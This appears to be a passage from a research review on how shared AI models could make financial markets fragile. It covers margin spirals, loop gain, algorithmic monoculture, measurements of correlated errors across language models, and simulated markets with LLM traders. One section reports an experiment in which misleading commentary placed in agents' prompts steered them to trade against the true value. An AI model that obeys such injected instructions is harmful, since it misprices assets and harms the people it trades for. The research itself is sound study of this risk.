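Shared errors can make a price wrong without making anyone sell in a hurry. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity* sets out the standard theory of forced selling. In their model, customers who want to sell arrive before customers who want to buy. Speculators buy from the first group and later sell to the second, using borrowed money. They must put up part of each purchase themselves, called the margin, and their total margin cannot exceed their capital.

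The market-neutral fund described earlier was at the start of a loss spiral when it had to close $72 million of its $600 million of positions to bring its leverage back to six. If those trades moved prices against it again, it would lose more money and have to close more positions.

The lender may also become nervous and raise the margin from a sixth of each position to a fifth, which lowers the maximum leverage from six to five. The fund's remaining $88 million then supports only $440 million of positions, so it has to close $160 million instead of $72 million. Its trades make prices swing more, which may lead the lender to raise the margin further, in a feedback loop called a margin spiral.

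Whether lenders raise margins depends on what they know. A lender who knows a price is only temporarily low should ask for less margin, because the borrower will probably profit from the rebound. A lender who sees only prices may ask for more, mistaking the effects of hurried selling for a lasting increase in risk. Lenders raised margins in October 1987. One New York bank raised its requirement for all the stock exchange's official market makers from 25% to 30%, which cut the largest position they could hold by a sixth. By the end of trading on 19 October, thirteen market-making units had no money left to buy with.

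Brunnermeier and Pedersen calculate how far the price falls for each dollar of capital that speculators lose. Without a spiral the answer is 1/k, where k depends on the margin and on how readily customers respond to a lower price. With spirals it becomes

$$\frac{1}{k-l}=\frac{1}{k}\left[1+\frac{l}{k}+\left(\frac{l}{k}\right)^2+\cdots\right],$$

where l measures the feedback from losses on existing holdings and from rising margins. Each term in the bracket is one more trip around the loop. The two feedbacks add up in l, but their effects on the price more than add up. If each of them alone makes l/k equal to 0.3, each alone enlarges the fall by 43%. Together they make l/k equal to 0.6, and the fall is 150% larger.

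The price can also drop suddenly. In one numerical example, a share is worth $120 and speculators have $900 in capital. The price can be stable at either $120 or about $94. At the lower price, margins are so high that speculators cannot afford to buy enough shares to raise it. If they lose $150, they can no longer sustain a price of $120, and only a low price is stable.

These results assume that speculators are near their limits and cannot raise new capital until the crisis is over. If speculators have capital to spare, a small loss does not move the price.

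### Why traders take positions that are too large

Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, gives two reasons why traders who understand all this may still not keep a large reserve. One is that a trader often cannot know how many others are entering the same trade. This is most serious for strategies that Stein calls unanchored, which do not rely on an independent estimate of what the asset is worth, such as buying stocks that have recently risen. A trader who buys a bond at $95 because it is worth $100 will stop when others have pushed the price to $100, but a trader who buys whatever has been rising gets no such warning, since other people's purchases look like a further reason to buy.

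For example, suppose a strategy can absorb $500 million before its profits disappear. A fund that expects nine competitors might invest $50 million. If there are nineteen competitors instead, and all twenty funds reason the same way, they will invest $1 billion in total. That is twice what the strategy can absorb, even though no fund was reckless given what it knew.

Stein's other reason is borrowing. Each trader chooses the leverage best for its own profits and ignores that its forced sales would lower the price for everyone else. Total borrowing can therefore be too high, and a severe crash more likely, even if every trader has correctly calculated its own risk.

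### The loop gain

Kohli summarises such feedback in one number, the loop gain κ, which is the fraction of a price fall that reappears as a further fall because of the selling it triggers. An initial fall Δp causes a further fall of κΔp, which causes another of κ²Δp, and so on. If κ is below 1, the total is

$$\Delta p\,(1+\kappa+\kappa^2+\cdots)=\frac{\Delta p}{1-\kappa}.$$

A shock of 2% with κ = 0.5 produces falls of 2%, 1%, 0.5% and so on, which add up to 4%. With κ = 0.8, the falls are 2%, 1.6%, 1.28% and so on, which add up to 10%. If κ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit. The ratio l/k in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formula plays the same role as κ.

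The loop gain, κ, depends on how much money is managed under a selling rule, how much those funds sell after a given fall, and how far their sales move the price. Under the portfolio insurance rule described earlier, a $100 million fund sold $20 million of shares when prices fell 10%, which is 2% of the fund's value for each 1% fall. Suppose that funds with this rule own an eighth of the market, and that selling shares worth 1% of the market lowers prices by 2%. After a 1% fall, the funds sell 2% of their eighth, or 0.25% of the market, which lowers prices by another 0.5%, so κ is 0.5. If they owned a fifth of the market, κ would be 0.8, and if they owned a quarter, it would be 1.

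This calculation assumes linear impact, meaning that selling twice as much moves the price twice as far. Under the square-root rule, selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. Suppose selling a full day's normal volume lowers a price by 3%, and each 1% fall triggers the sale of another half day's volume. With linear impact, the 3% fall would trigger sales that lower the price by another 4.5%, then by another 6.75%, and so on without limit. Under the square-root rule, the fall stops at 6%. A 6% fall triggers the sale of three days' volume, which brings the total to four days' volume, and selling that much lowers the price by 3% × √4 = 6%.

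Concave impact therefore keeps a selling spiral from growing without limit, but the price can still fall a long way. Under the square-root rule, impact is also proportional to the stock's usual daily move, which grows in a crisis. If the daily move doubles in the example, the price falls by almost 20% instead of 6%. The limit on the spiral also depends on somebody continuing to buy, and in August 2007 some market makers appear to have stopped.

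In this theory, a shared base model increases the initial shock, because correlated views make the agents' combined orders larger. A shared selling rule acts through κ, which depends on selling rules and leverage. In Kohli's approximate formula for extreme losses, doubling the correlation between agents' trades increases the loss by only 19%, because the loss grows with the fourth root of the correlation. Raising κ from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the loss by 2.5.

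### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that firms may all adopt the same algorithm even though they would all do better without it. Their proof does not assume a crash or any other unexpected event.

In their hiring example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates, or it can use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The two firms' recruiters make unrelated errors. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and the other firm then hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

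First suppose the algorithm is exactly as accurate as the recruiters and one firm already uses it. If the other firm also uses the algorithm and has to pick second, it gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own recruiters, it usually gets their first choice, so it prefers them.

If the algorithm improves enough, a firm whose competitor uses it will get the same expected result from the algorithm as from recruiters. But a firm with recruiters would do better if its competitor also used recruiters, because a less accurate competitor more often leaves the best candidate for the other firm. So both firms would be better off if neither used the algorithm. If the algorithm improves slightly more, each firm does best by using it, whatever the other does, but both still end up worse off than if neither used it.

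The proof requires that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is still better, on average, than that list's second choice. It also requires that a firm does better when its competitor ranks candidates less accurately. Both conditions hold in some common models of ranking errors but not in all. In one standard model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In an example with 15 candidates, a firm does better using the same ranking as its competitor than using an equally accurate independent one.

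The loss can also be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, the hires are worth about 4% less in total. In another, with three firms, each firm's result falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the recruiters, everyone gains by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to welfare there.

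Only one firm can hire a given person, but any number of funds can buy the same stock, at increasingly bad prices. The theorem also leaves out borrowing and forced sales. Still, as in hiring, a fund that chooses the most accurate model has no reason to consider the harm to others of adding one more competitor with the same views.

### Why AI could make a run faster

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, model institutions that each choose whether to stay or run, and running becomes more attractive the more the others run. They argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe because institutions using it process information better, rely on common data and act more quickly.

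Bad news is a better guide to what a competitor will do when both funds use the same data, so it can lead a fund to sell when it would otherwise stay. In a hypothetical example, a fund that stays earns $1 million if its competitor also stays, but loses $4 million if the competitor sells first. Selling now earns nothing, so the fund should stay as long as it thinks the chance that the competitor will sell is below 20%. The fund then receives a bad signal about the market. If the two funds use separate sources, it may put the chance that the competitor saw the same thing and will sell at 15%, and stay. If it knows that both use the same data and similar models, it may put the chance at 60%, and sell.

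Better information processing helps institutions recognise false alarms, so fewer of them sell without good reason on ordinary days. It also helps more of them recognise a real danger at once and sell. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect calmer ordinary days and worse crises, so a long quiet period would not be evidence of safety. Faster selling also leaves the authorities less time to lend money or calm the market.

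The argument assumes that the financial system is already vulnerable. AI amplifies the effects of leverage, scarce liquidity and opacity, so its effect would be much smaller if there were little borrowing and plenty of buyers. The model also does not establish how similar real AI systems are. If they interpret the same data differently, each can infer less from a bad signal about what its competitors will do.

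### Correlated errors, positions and sales

None of these theories shows that a shared base model leads to a crash. The formulas for the effective number start from correlated errors. The theories of spirals start from traders who already hold similar positions and are close to their limits. Connecting the two requires assuming that correlated errors lead agents to hold similar positions, and that those agents are close to their limits.

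Correlated errors lead to correlated positions. Suppose two agents score 1,000 stocks, the correlation between their scores is 0.5, and each buys its 100 favourites. If the scores follow a bell curve, the two portfolios share about a third of their stocks, which is far more than the tenth expected by chance but still far from identical. If the agents were told to buy only their ten favourites, they would share a smaller fraction, but their overlapping money would be in fewer companies.

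Holders of similar positions also sell at the same time, although a fund without debts can often wait. The effect depends on what they sell, too. Kohli points out that agents that all prefer one stock to another buy the first and sell the second, which moves those two prices but takes little money out of the market as a whole. For the whole market to fall, many investors have to reduce their total shareholdings at once, and risk rules and margin calls are more likely to cause this than a shared opinion about a company.

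Tests that compare the mistakes of different models can therefore give a value for ρ but not for κ, which depends on how much the agents' owners borrow and when they are forced to sell.

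## Tests of whether models with a common origin make the same errors

Researchers measure how correlated AI agents' errors are by asking several models the same questions and checking whether they get the same ones wrong. Two rival funds might rent the same model, use different models from one developer, or each fine-tune the same base model on private data. Most of the evidence concerns identical copies or clearly different models, and very little concerns separate fine-tunes of one base model, the case that matters most for funds that do their own fine-tuning.

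### Ten copies of one model

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) set up small prediction markets in which agents bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. All ten agents were identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each correct answer was paired with a random wrong one. Each agent started with $100. On its turn, it saw the current price, chose an answer, stated how confident it was, and bought shares in that answer if its confidence was higher than the price.

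Begin and colleagues scored each agent's answers to 50 questions as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then correlated the scores between agents. The average correlation was 0.70. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, ten such agents provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. On many questions, all ten agents were right or all ten were wrong, which would be rare if their errors were independent.

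More agents did not help. With 5 to 40 agents, the effective number stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market picked the right answer 66% to 70% of the time. A single agent outside any market was right 70.2% of the time. That difference is within the margin of error, so the extra copies probably did no harm.

Some of the 0.70 correlation could come from copying, since each agent saw a price that earlier agents had moved. Some of these markets also contained agents instructed to bet against the truth. In ten-agent markets without them, the correlation was 0.66. Begin and colleagues also ran models separately. Copies of Llama had a correlation of 0.59, and copies of Mistral had 0.83. The average over four small models from different developers was 0.68, so most of the similarity does not depend on agents seeing each other's trades.

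Pairs of different models had a lower correlation, 0.40, than pairs of copies. Ten agents with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.2 uncorrelated ones. TruthfulQA may inflate all these figures, because models learn the same popular misconceptions from the same websites.

Two copies of a model give different answers only because a model chooses its words partly at random. The correlation between copies therefore measures how consistent the model is. Let p<sub>q</sub> be the probability that the model gets question q wrong, and p̄ the average of p<sub>q</sub> over all questions. If the copies answer independently, the correlation between their errors is

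$$\rho_{\text{copies}}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_q)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}.$$

Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time on half of the questions and 80% of the time on the other half. The variance of p<sub>q</sub> is 0.09, and the correlation between copies is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. If training makes the model more decisive, so that the error rates become 5% and 95%, it still gets half of its answers wrong, but the correlation rises to 0.81. A single owner may well prefer the decisive version because it repeats its decisions, but a market with a thousand copies has less to gain from it because the copies make the same errors more often.

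### Before and after preference training

Begin and colleagues think that preference optimization has this effect. Developers usually start fine-tuning by having the model imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. In the next stage, preference optimization, people or another model compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started. Begin and colleagues studied direct preference optimization, which trains the model on these comparisons without a separate model that scores answers.

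If such training concentrates the model's responses on a single answer, copies should agree more often afterwards. Begin and colleagues compared copies from before the training with copies from after it.

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
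| Princeton checkpoints, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Tulu 3 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models at each stage of training. In the smaller version, a further stage of reinforcement learning raised the correlation slightly, to 0.83, but the increase is within the margin of error.

The Princeton checkpoints, saved versions of a model trained at Princeton University, show the biggest increase in correlation but are the weakest evidence. Before preference training, this model chose the right one of two answers 54.3% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. A model that mostly guesses has little correlation with its own copies, so its correlation had unusually large room to rise. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the result and treat Tulu's increases of 0.24 and 0.28 as their main estimates.

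The Tulu results are good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike. The same training might make models from different developers more alike too, since developers reward similar answers, but Begin and colleagues measured the change only among copies. They also used only questions with two possible answers and no model above 70 billion parameters, so the increase in similarity could be quite different for a leading model that decides how many shares to buy.

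### Seven models in 64 trading situations

Ross and colleagues used a task closer to trading. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations, which differed in the gap between price and fair value, the recent price trend, volatility and analysts' views. Each model answered five times per situation, and the researchers averaged the five answers.

To separate the corrective part of each model's trading from the rest, they fitted a straight line for each model,

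$$a=\beta_0+\beta_1 G+r,$$

where a is the amount the model buys or sells, G is the gap between value and price, and r is the residual, their estimate of the non-corrective part. For example, if a model usually buys two shares for each dollar by which a stock is too cheap, the line predicts 40 shares for a gap of $20. If it buys 55, the residual is 15. Two models have correlated residuals if they tend to buy more than their own lines predict in the same situations.

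According to Ross and colleagues, averaging very many models like these seven would leave a variance of 0.010, against 0.021 for a single model. This implies an average correlation of a little under 0.5 across the 21 pairs the seven models form, close to the 0.48 that Kohli uses for the part of a model's view common to all providers.

The correlation was higher for more capable pairs, whether Ross and colleagues measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam (p < 0.001), or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers (p = 0.001). Coming from the same provider made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.39).

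These p-values overstate the certainty of the results. An ordinary regression treats the 21 pairs as independent observations, but they come from only seven models. Each model belongs to six pairs, so one unusual model affects more than a quarter of the data. The two capability measures also rank some models differently. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-nano, for instance, has the second-lowest exam score on the study's list of models but the third-highest rating.

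The result for shared providers is weaker still. The list has eight models, two from each of four developers, so any seven of them include only three pairs with a common developer. With three pairs, the test could miss even a substantial effect. Models from one company can also have little in common. Meta's two, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 4 Scout, belong to different generations and differ greatly in size.

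Residuals can be correlated without reflecting a shared mistake, since the non-corrective part of a trade can be well reasoned, but similar orders push a price the same way whatever the reason for them. Weaker models may also respond more erratically, which would lower the correlation between them. Part of the increase in correlation with capability could therefore come from this noise rather than from stronger models having more in common.

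### Hundreds of models on exam questions

Larger studies use exam questions, for which thousands of answers from hundreds of models are already public. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Unlike simpler comparisons, this method doesn't make two good models look alike merely because both are usually right.

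Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford University. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random errors would match a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Common training does not explain all of this agreement. Kim and colleagues point out that some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so human students would also agree more often than chance.

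A common developer raised agreement slightly. On Helm, the expected agreement between two models of average accuracy was about 60% if they came from different developers and 62% if they came from the same one. For two models from different developers that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, it was 74%. On Hugging Face, a common developer added 7 percentage points and a common architecture added 8.

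"Architecture" here means only the program code that runs a model, which Hugging Face records as a label. Unrelated developers often use the same code. For example, the label for Meta's Llama models also covers models trained by the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Two models with the same architecture may therefore have no common pretraining, so the 8 points do not measure the effect of a common base model.

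*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts agreement for what accuracy alone would produce:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where c<sub>obs</sub> is the observed agreement and c<sub>exp</sub> is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate. In a simplified example that counts only right and wrong, two unrelated models with 90% accuracy are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so c<sub>exp</sub> is 0.82. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ<sub>p</sub> is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

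Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. The similarity of the models' errors rose with accuracy, and rose faster among models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The study deliberately compared only models from different developers, so it did not test the effect of a common base. It does suggest that mixing developers will remove less of the correlation as models improve. Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used the Hugging Face leaderboard, so their findings are not fully independent.

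### Forecasts and stock ratings

An investor cares more about predictions than about exam answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models probably knew from their training data. Spiro contrasts this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

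The 0.77 correlation is less alarming than it sounds, because an event that surprises everyone counts as a shared error. Spiro defines the error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently pick numbers near 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and half of the events happen. The outcome contributes 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the forecaster's own choices contribute only 0.01. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, even though they have only the questions in common. A fair comparison would require human forecasts of the same events, scored in the same way.

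*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) has the same difficulty, but it allows a comparison within and between developers. It covers four Claude models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models on events from the betting site Polymarket. For events after the models' training data ended, the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.62, up from 0.42 for earlier events. The correlation averaged 0.75 for pairs of Claude models and was 0.56 for the two Qwen models. These figures imply an average of about 0.53 for pairs of one Claude and one Qwen model. The higher correlation among the Claude models looks like an effect of common origin, but the Qwen models were smaller, so differences in ability could explain part of the gap.

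There is less evidence on stocks. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, cite a study in which eight language models' stock-price predictions moved together. They also gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google a position in one stock. All three sold the whole position after a single fake headline, though many people might have done the same.

Giving models the same information can also make them more alike. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models rated stocks based on analysts' reports, and their ratings became more similar when the reports included the analyst's own recommendation. Models followed even made-up recommendations to some extent, though how much they did so varied widely.

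### Why common origin matters in one study and not in another

Begin and colleagues found that a common model raises the correlation from 0.40 to 0.68, while Ross and colleagues found no significant effect of a common provider. These results are compatible because Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models, while Ross and colleagues' panel contained only different models, a few of them from the same company.

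The two studies also handled randomness differently. Begin and colleagues correlated single answers, so random variation kept the correlation between even identical copies below 1. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers, which removes much of this variation. Dividing the correlation between different models by the correlation between copies, a standard correction for noisy measurements, makes the studies more comparable. For Begin and colleagues' models, this gives 0.40/0.68, or about 0.58. Ross and colleagues' average correlation of a little under 0.5 is fairly close, given how different the tasks were.

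*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) made both comparisons on the same Fermi estimates, which are rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from two different models. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than other pairs. Thirty copies of one model were equivalent to only 1.1 independent models. Errors on this task were unusually consistent, so the figures should not be applied to trading, but the order of the correlations is the same as in the other studies.

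| Study | Copies of one model | Different models, same developer or family | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, correlation of wrong answers | 0.68 | not measured | 0.40 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, correlation of errors | 0.91 | no clear difference from other pairs | 0.59 for all different models |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, correlation of squared errors on new events | not measured | 0.75 (Claude), 0.56 (Qwen) | about 0.53 |
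| Kim and colleagues, same wrong answer on Helm | not measured | 62% | 60% |

The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row make sense.

A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues compared firms that share one model with firms that use different models. Twenty firms ranked the same applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, the chance that an applicant gets no interview anywhere would be 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%. If all the firms used the same ranking, 75% of applicants would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job and rightly rejected. The share was somewhat higher when all the models came from a single company, but this increase was small compared with the effect of putting every firm on one model.

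For trading agents, this suggests that the number of funds using the same model matters more than the number using models from the same company. A company may sell several models, so counting its customers would not show how many use the same one. The tests of copies also probably overstate the similarity of real agents, because the copies had the same instructions and data. Begin and colleagues found that giving agents different roles lowers the correlation, and two funds' agents would differ in many other ways too.

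### Separate fine-tunes of one base model

Suppose two funds download the same base model and fine-tune it, one on company reports and the other on its own past trades. Their agents now differ but share all of their pretraining. There is little direct evidence on how similar their errors would be.

The closest test is in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), by Li, Sarna and Lin, researchers at the reinsurer Munich Re and its subsidiary Hartford Steam Boiler. They fine-tuned eight base models, each with two to eight billion parameters, separately on four collections of text. Two were financial, one of news sentences labelled positive, negative or neutral and one of tweets labelled bullish, bearish or neutral. The others were tweets sorted by emotion and news articles sorted by topic.

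In one study, base models that did well after fine-tuning on one kind of sentiment also tended to do well on the other kinds. The pattern was weaker for news topics. So the quality of a base model carries over to the models fine-tuned from it, at least for similar tasks.

But Li and colleagues correlated overall error rates, and crowding depends on whether agents make errors in the same cases. Two fine-tuned models that each misjudge 10% of companies would have identical error rates whether they misjudged the same companies or entirely different ones. The comparison could not have distinguished these two situations, because each fine-tuned model answered a different set of test questions.

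Li and colleagues did compare errors on the same cases in another experiment, but there they fine-tuned eight different base models on the same collection of financial news. They found correlated errors across many of the pairs. Funds with different base models could therefore still make similar mistakes if they fine-tune on the same public data. The experiment has no comparison with models fine-tuned on separate data, so it does not show how much of the correlation came from the common data.

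The Hugging Face sample is better suited to this test. Many of its 349 models are versions of Qwen or Llama that private individuals fine-tuned and uploaded, sometimes several from the same base. Kim and colleagues did not separate pairs with the same base from pairs that only run on the same code. Someone could trace each model to its base and repeat the analysis, although many of the uploads are blends of several existing models, and the analysis would still rely on exam questions, which are a poor substitute for stocks.

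Kim and colleagues mention two pairs of models with very high agreement. One pair is Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B, which is based on it and can also process images. When both were wrong on Helm, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. This shows how much one model can inherit from another, but a developer adding image processing has little reason to change the answers to text questions. A fund that trains a model on its own profits and losses, by contrast, is trying to change the model's decisions.

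The other pair is Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer. They gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Two funds could therefore buy models with different names from different companies and get almost the same answers.

Begin and colleagues came close to testing whether fine-tuning by different owners is enough to make models with a common base err on different questions. The Allen Institute built Tulu 3 on the Llama 3.1 base models, which Meta also fine-tuned into its own instruction-following versions. Begin and colleagues measured the correlation among copies of Tulu and among copies of Meta's model, but did not report the correlation between the two, which is the measurement that would answer the question.

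A reasonable guess is that the correlation between models privately fine-tuned from a common base lies between the 0.40 for different models and the 0.68 for identical copies. It would be 0.40 if sharing a base added nothing to the correlation found between unrelated models, and 0.68 if private fine-tuning did not reduce the correlation at all.

The amount of fine-tuning a fund does would probably affect how closely its agent resembles others built on the same base model. A common method, which Li and colleagues used, needs relatively little computing power because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, so much of the base model's behaviour may survive. Fine-tuning could even make agents more alike if funds all use the past returns of the same stocks, because their models may learn the same patterns.

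## Experimental markets with language models as traders

Researchers can measure how often models err together by comparing their answers to questions and their forecasts, but nobody trades on those responses. In an experimental market, the agents' orders move a price, and in some designs the researchers also know what the asset is worth. They can then see whether shared errors push the price away from that value, and whether agents built on different models take opposite sides of trades.

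### A market with a known value

In addition to their panel of seven models, Ross and colleagues built a simulated market for a single asset. The asset's true value is 100 at first, jumps to 120 in round 33 and drops to 90 in round 66 of a 100-round run. Every round, each agent sees the current price, recent prices, its own cash and holdings, and a slightly inaccurate estimate of the true value. It then decides how many units to buy or sell. The other participants are noise traders, who buy and sell random amounts, and a market maker, who always quotes buying and selling prices 0.5% apart. After each round, the price changes according to the rule

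$$P_t=P_{t-1}+\delta\,\frac{\text{net}_t}{N},$$

where net<sub>t</sub> is the number of units bought minus the number sold, N is the number of traders and δ sets how strongly the price reacts to orders.

Ross and colleagues replaced more and more of the noise traders with language models. Each market used a single model, either Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. With all three, the average distance between the price and the true value shrank steadily as the models' share grew. When every trader was a language model, the distance was 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet.

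The ranking matches how aggressively the models traded. For each dollar of difference between value and price, Gemini typically bought 1.51 units, Haiku 1.25 and Sonnet 1.15. If all agents buy λ units per dollar, the price moves by δλ times the gap each round, leaving a fraction 1 − δλ of it. With δ at 0.1, Gemini agents would close half of a gap in a little over four rounds, and Sonnet agents would need between five and six. Agreement among the agents is useful here because they are right about the value.

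The same rule implies that agreement among agents can be harmful even when their information is correct. In a thin market, where δ is high, δλ can exceed 1. The agents' combined orders then push the price past the true value, and if δλ exceeds 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. The reported markets were far from that threshold, since their prices settled close to the true value.

The rule also divides net orders by the number of traders. If twice as many agents send the same orders, both net<sub>t</sub> and N double, and the price moves by the same amount. The market therefore can't show what happens when more money follows one model while the market's capacity to absorb trades stays the same, the situation that leads to crowding.

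### When every agent reads the same misleading commentary

In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues added eight short pieces of market commentary to every agent's prompt in every round. In the neutral version, the pieces mixed good and bad news, such as the company beating its earnings forecast or analysts being concerned. In the misleading version, all eight claimed that the estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on the lower figure.

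With neutral commentary, every order moved the price towards the true value. With misleading commentary, only 68% of Gemini's orders did so, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's, the last being below the 50% expected by chance. Under this commentary, the error in the price grew as language models replaced noise traders. Ross and colleagues report that it was five to seven times the noise-only baseline when all traders were language models.

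Suppose the true value has just risen to 120 and the price is still 100. An agent that trusts its estimate buys, but one that accepts the commentary lowers its estimate to between 92 and 96, concludes that the asset is too expensive, and sells. Since all agents read the same commentary, few of them buy, and each one that replaces a noise trader adds to the selling.

The direction of this result is clearer than its size, because a multiple of five to seven is hard to reconcile with the mechanism. If the price starts at 100 and only noise traders move it, it stays near 100 on average. The error is then at least 0 in the first third of the run, 20 in the second and 10 in the last, or at least 10 on average. Five times that is at least 50, but agents that fully accepted the commentary should stop selling when the price is 18 to 28 below the true value. Either the multiple refers to another baseline,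 such as the markets with neutral commentary, or the agents kept selling long after the commentary stopped giving them a reason to.

The commentary also gave the agents an instruction, so the experiment partly measures obedience. An agent that reads eight gloomy articles without such an instruction might be less influenced by them. Ross and colleagues did not test people on the same material, and they ran each condition only three times, compared with five in the first experiment.

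Ross and colleagues count the effect of the commentary as part of the common component of the agents' errors, which mixing model families cannot remove. This is plausible but untested, because every market contained only one family. The commentary also misled some of the three models noticeably more than others, which suggests that a mixed market might have done somewhat better than the worst single-model one.

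### Following the crowd and reading the same news

The misled agents acted alike without copying each other. Copying is a separate danger, which the Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested for in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2026). They repeated an experiment published by Cipriani and Guarino in 2009, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an imaginary asset. Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

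The asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability, and its price starts at 50. Each trader receives a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. White suggests that the asset is worth 100, and blue suggests 0. The traders act one after another and can see all earlier trades. Before learning the colour of their signal, they say what they would do for each colour. A trader who would buy on white and sell on blue is following the signal, while one who would buy on either colour because most others have bought is herding.

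In the first version of the experiment, a computer sets the price using all the information a perfectly rational trader would infer from past trades, so following one's own signal is always best. The models followed their own signals in 61% of their decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the models did so in 97% of their decisions and the professionals in 51%, even though following the crowd can be more profitable there.

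It can be profitable because the computer has less information than the trader. In the second version, the asset's value has only a 15% chance of changing and otherwise stays at 50. A trader who receives a signal knows that the value has changed and that the earlier trades probably came from people with signals of their own. The computer lacks this information, so it reacts cautiously. In the model behind the experiment, each purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.26 for the trader but only 1.17 for the computer. Each sale cancels the effect of one purchase.

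After four purchases and one sale, the trader should put the odds at 2.26³, or about 11.5 to 1, which makes the asset worth 92. The computer calculates odds of about 1.6 to 1 and sets the price at 62. A blue signal lowers the trader's estimate to 83, still far above the price, so the trader should buy regardless of the signal. In this situation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to sell on a blue signal. It reasoned that a blue signal means a 30% chance of 100, so the asset was worth 30, and it ignored what the earlier trades implied.

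None of the four models herded in either version. The professionals herded in only about 5–6% of their decisions, by Hansen and Lee's estimate. More often they refused to trade on either signal. The models' advantage therefore came mainly from using their signals more consistently, and less from avoiding herding.

The models also earned less by ignoring the crowd. When the prompt told them when herding would be profitable, they herded in 47% of their decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A fund would presumably want its agents to herd in those cases too. Hansen and Lee used the observed behaviour to simulate longer markets, in which the instructed agents usually brought the price to the true value faster. In a few runs, however, the first signals were wrong, and the agents followed one another to a price almost 100 away from the true value.

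Traders that rarely imitate one another can still behave very similarly. In the second version, Claude 3.7, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 always bought on a white signal and sold on a blue one, so they traded differently only when the experimenters had given them different signals.

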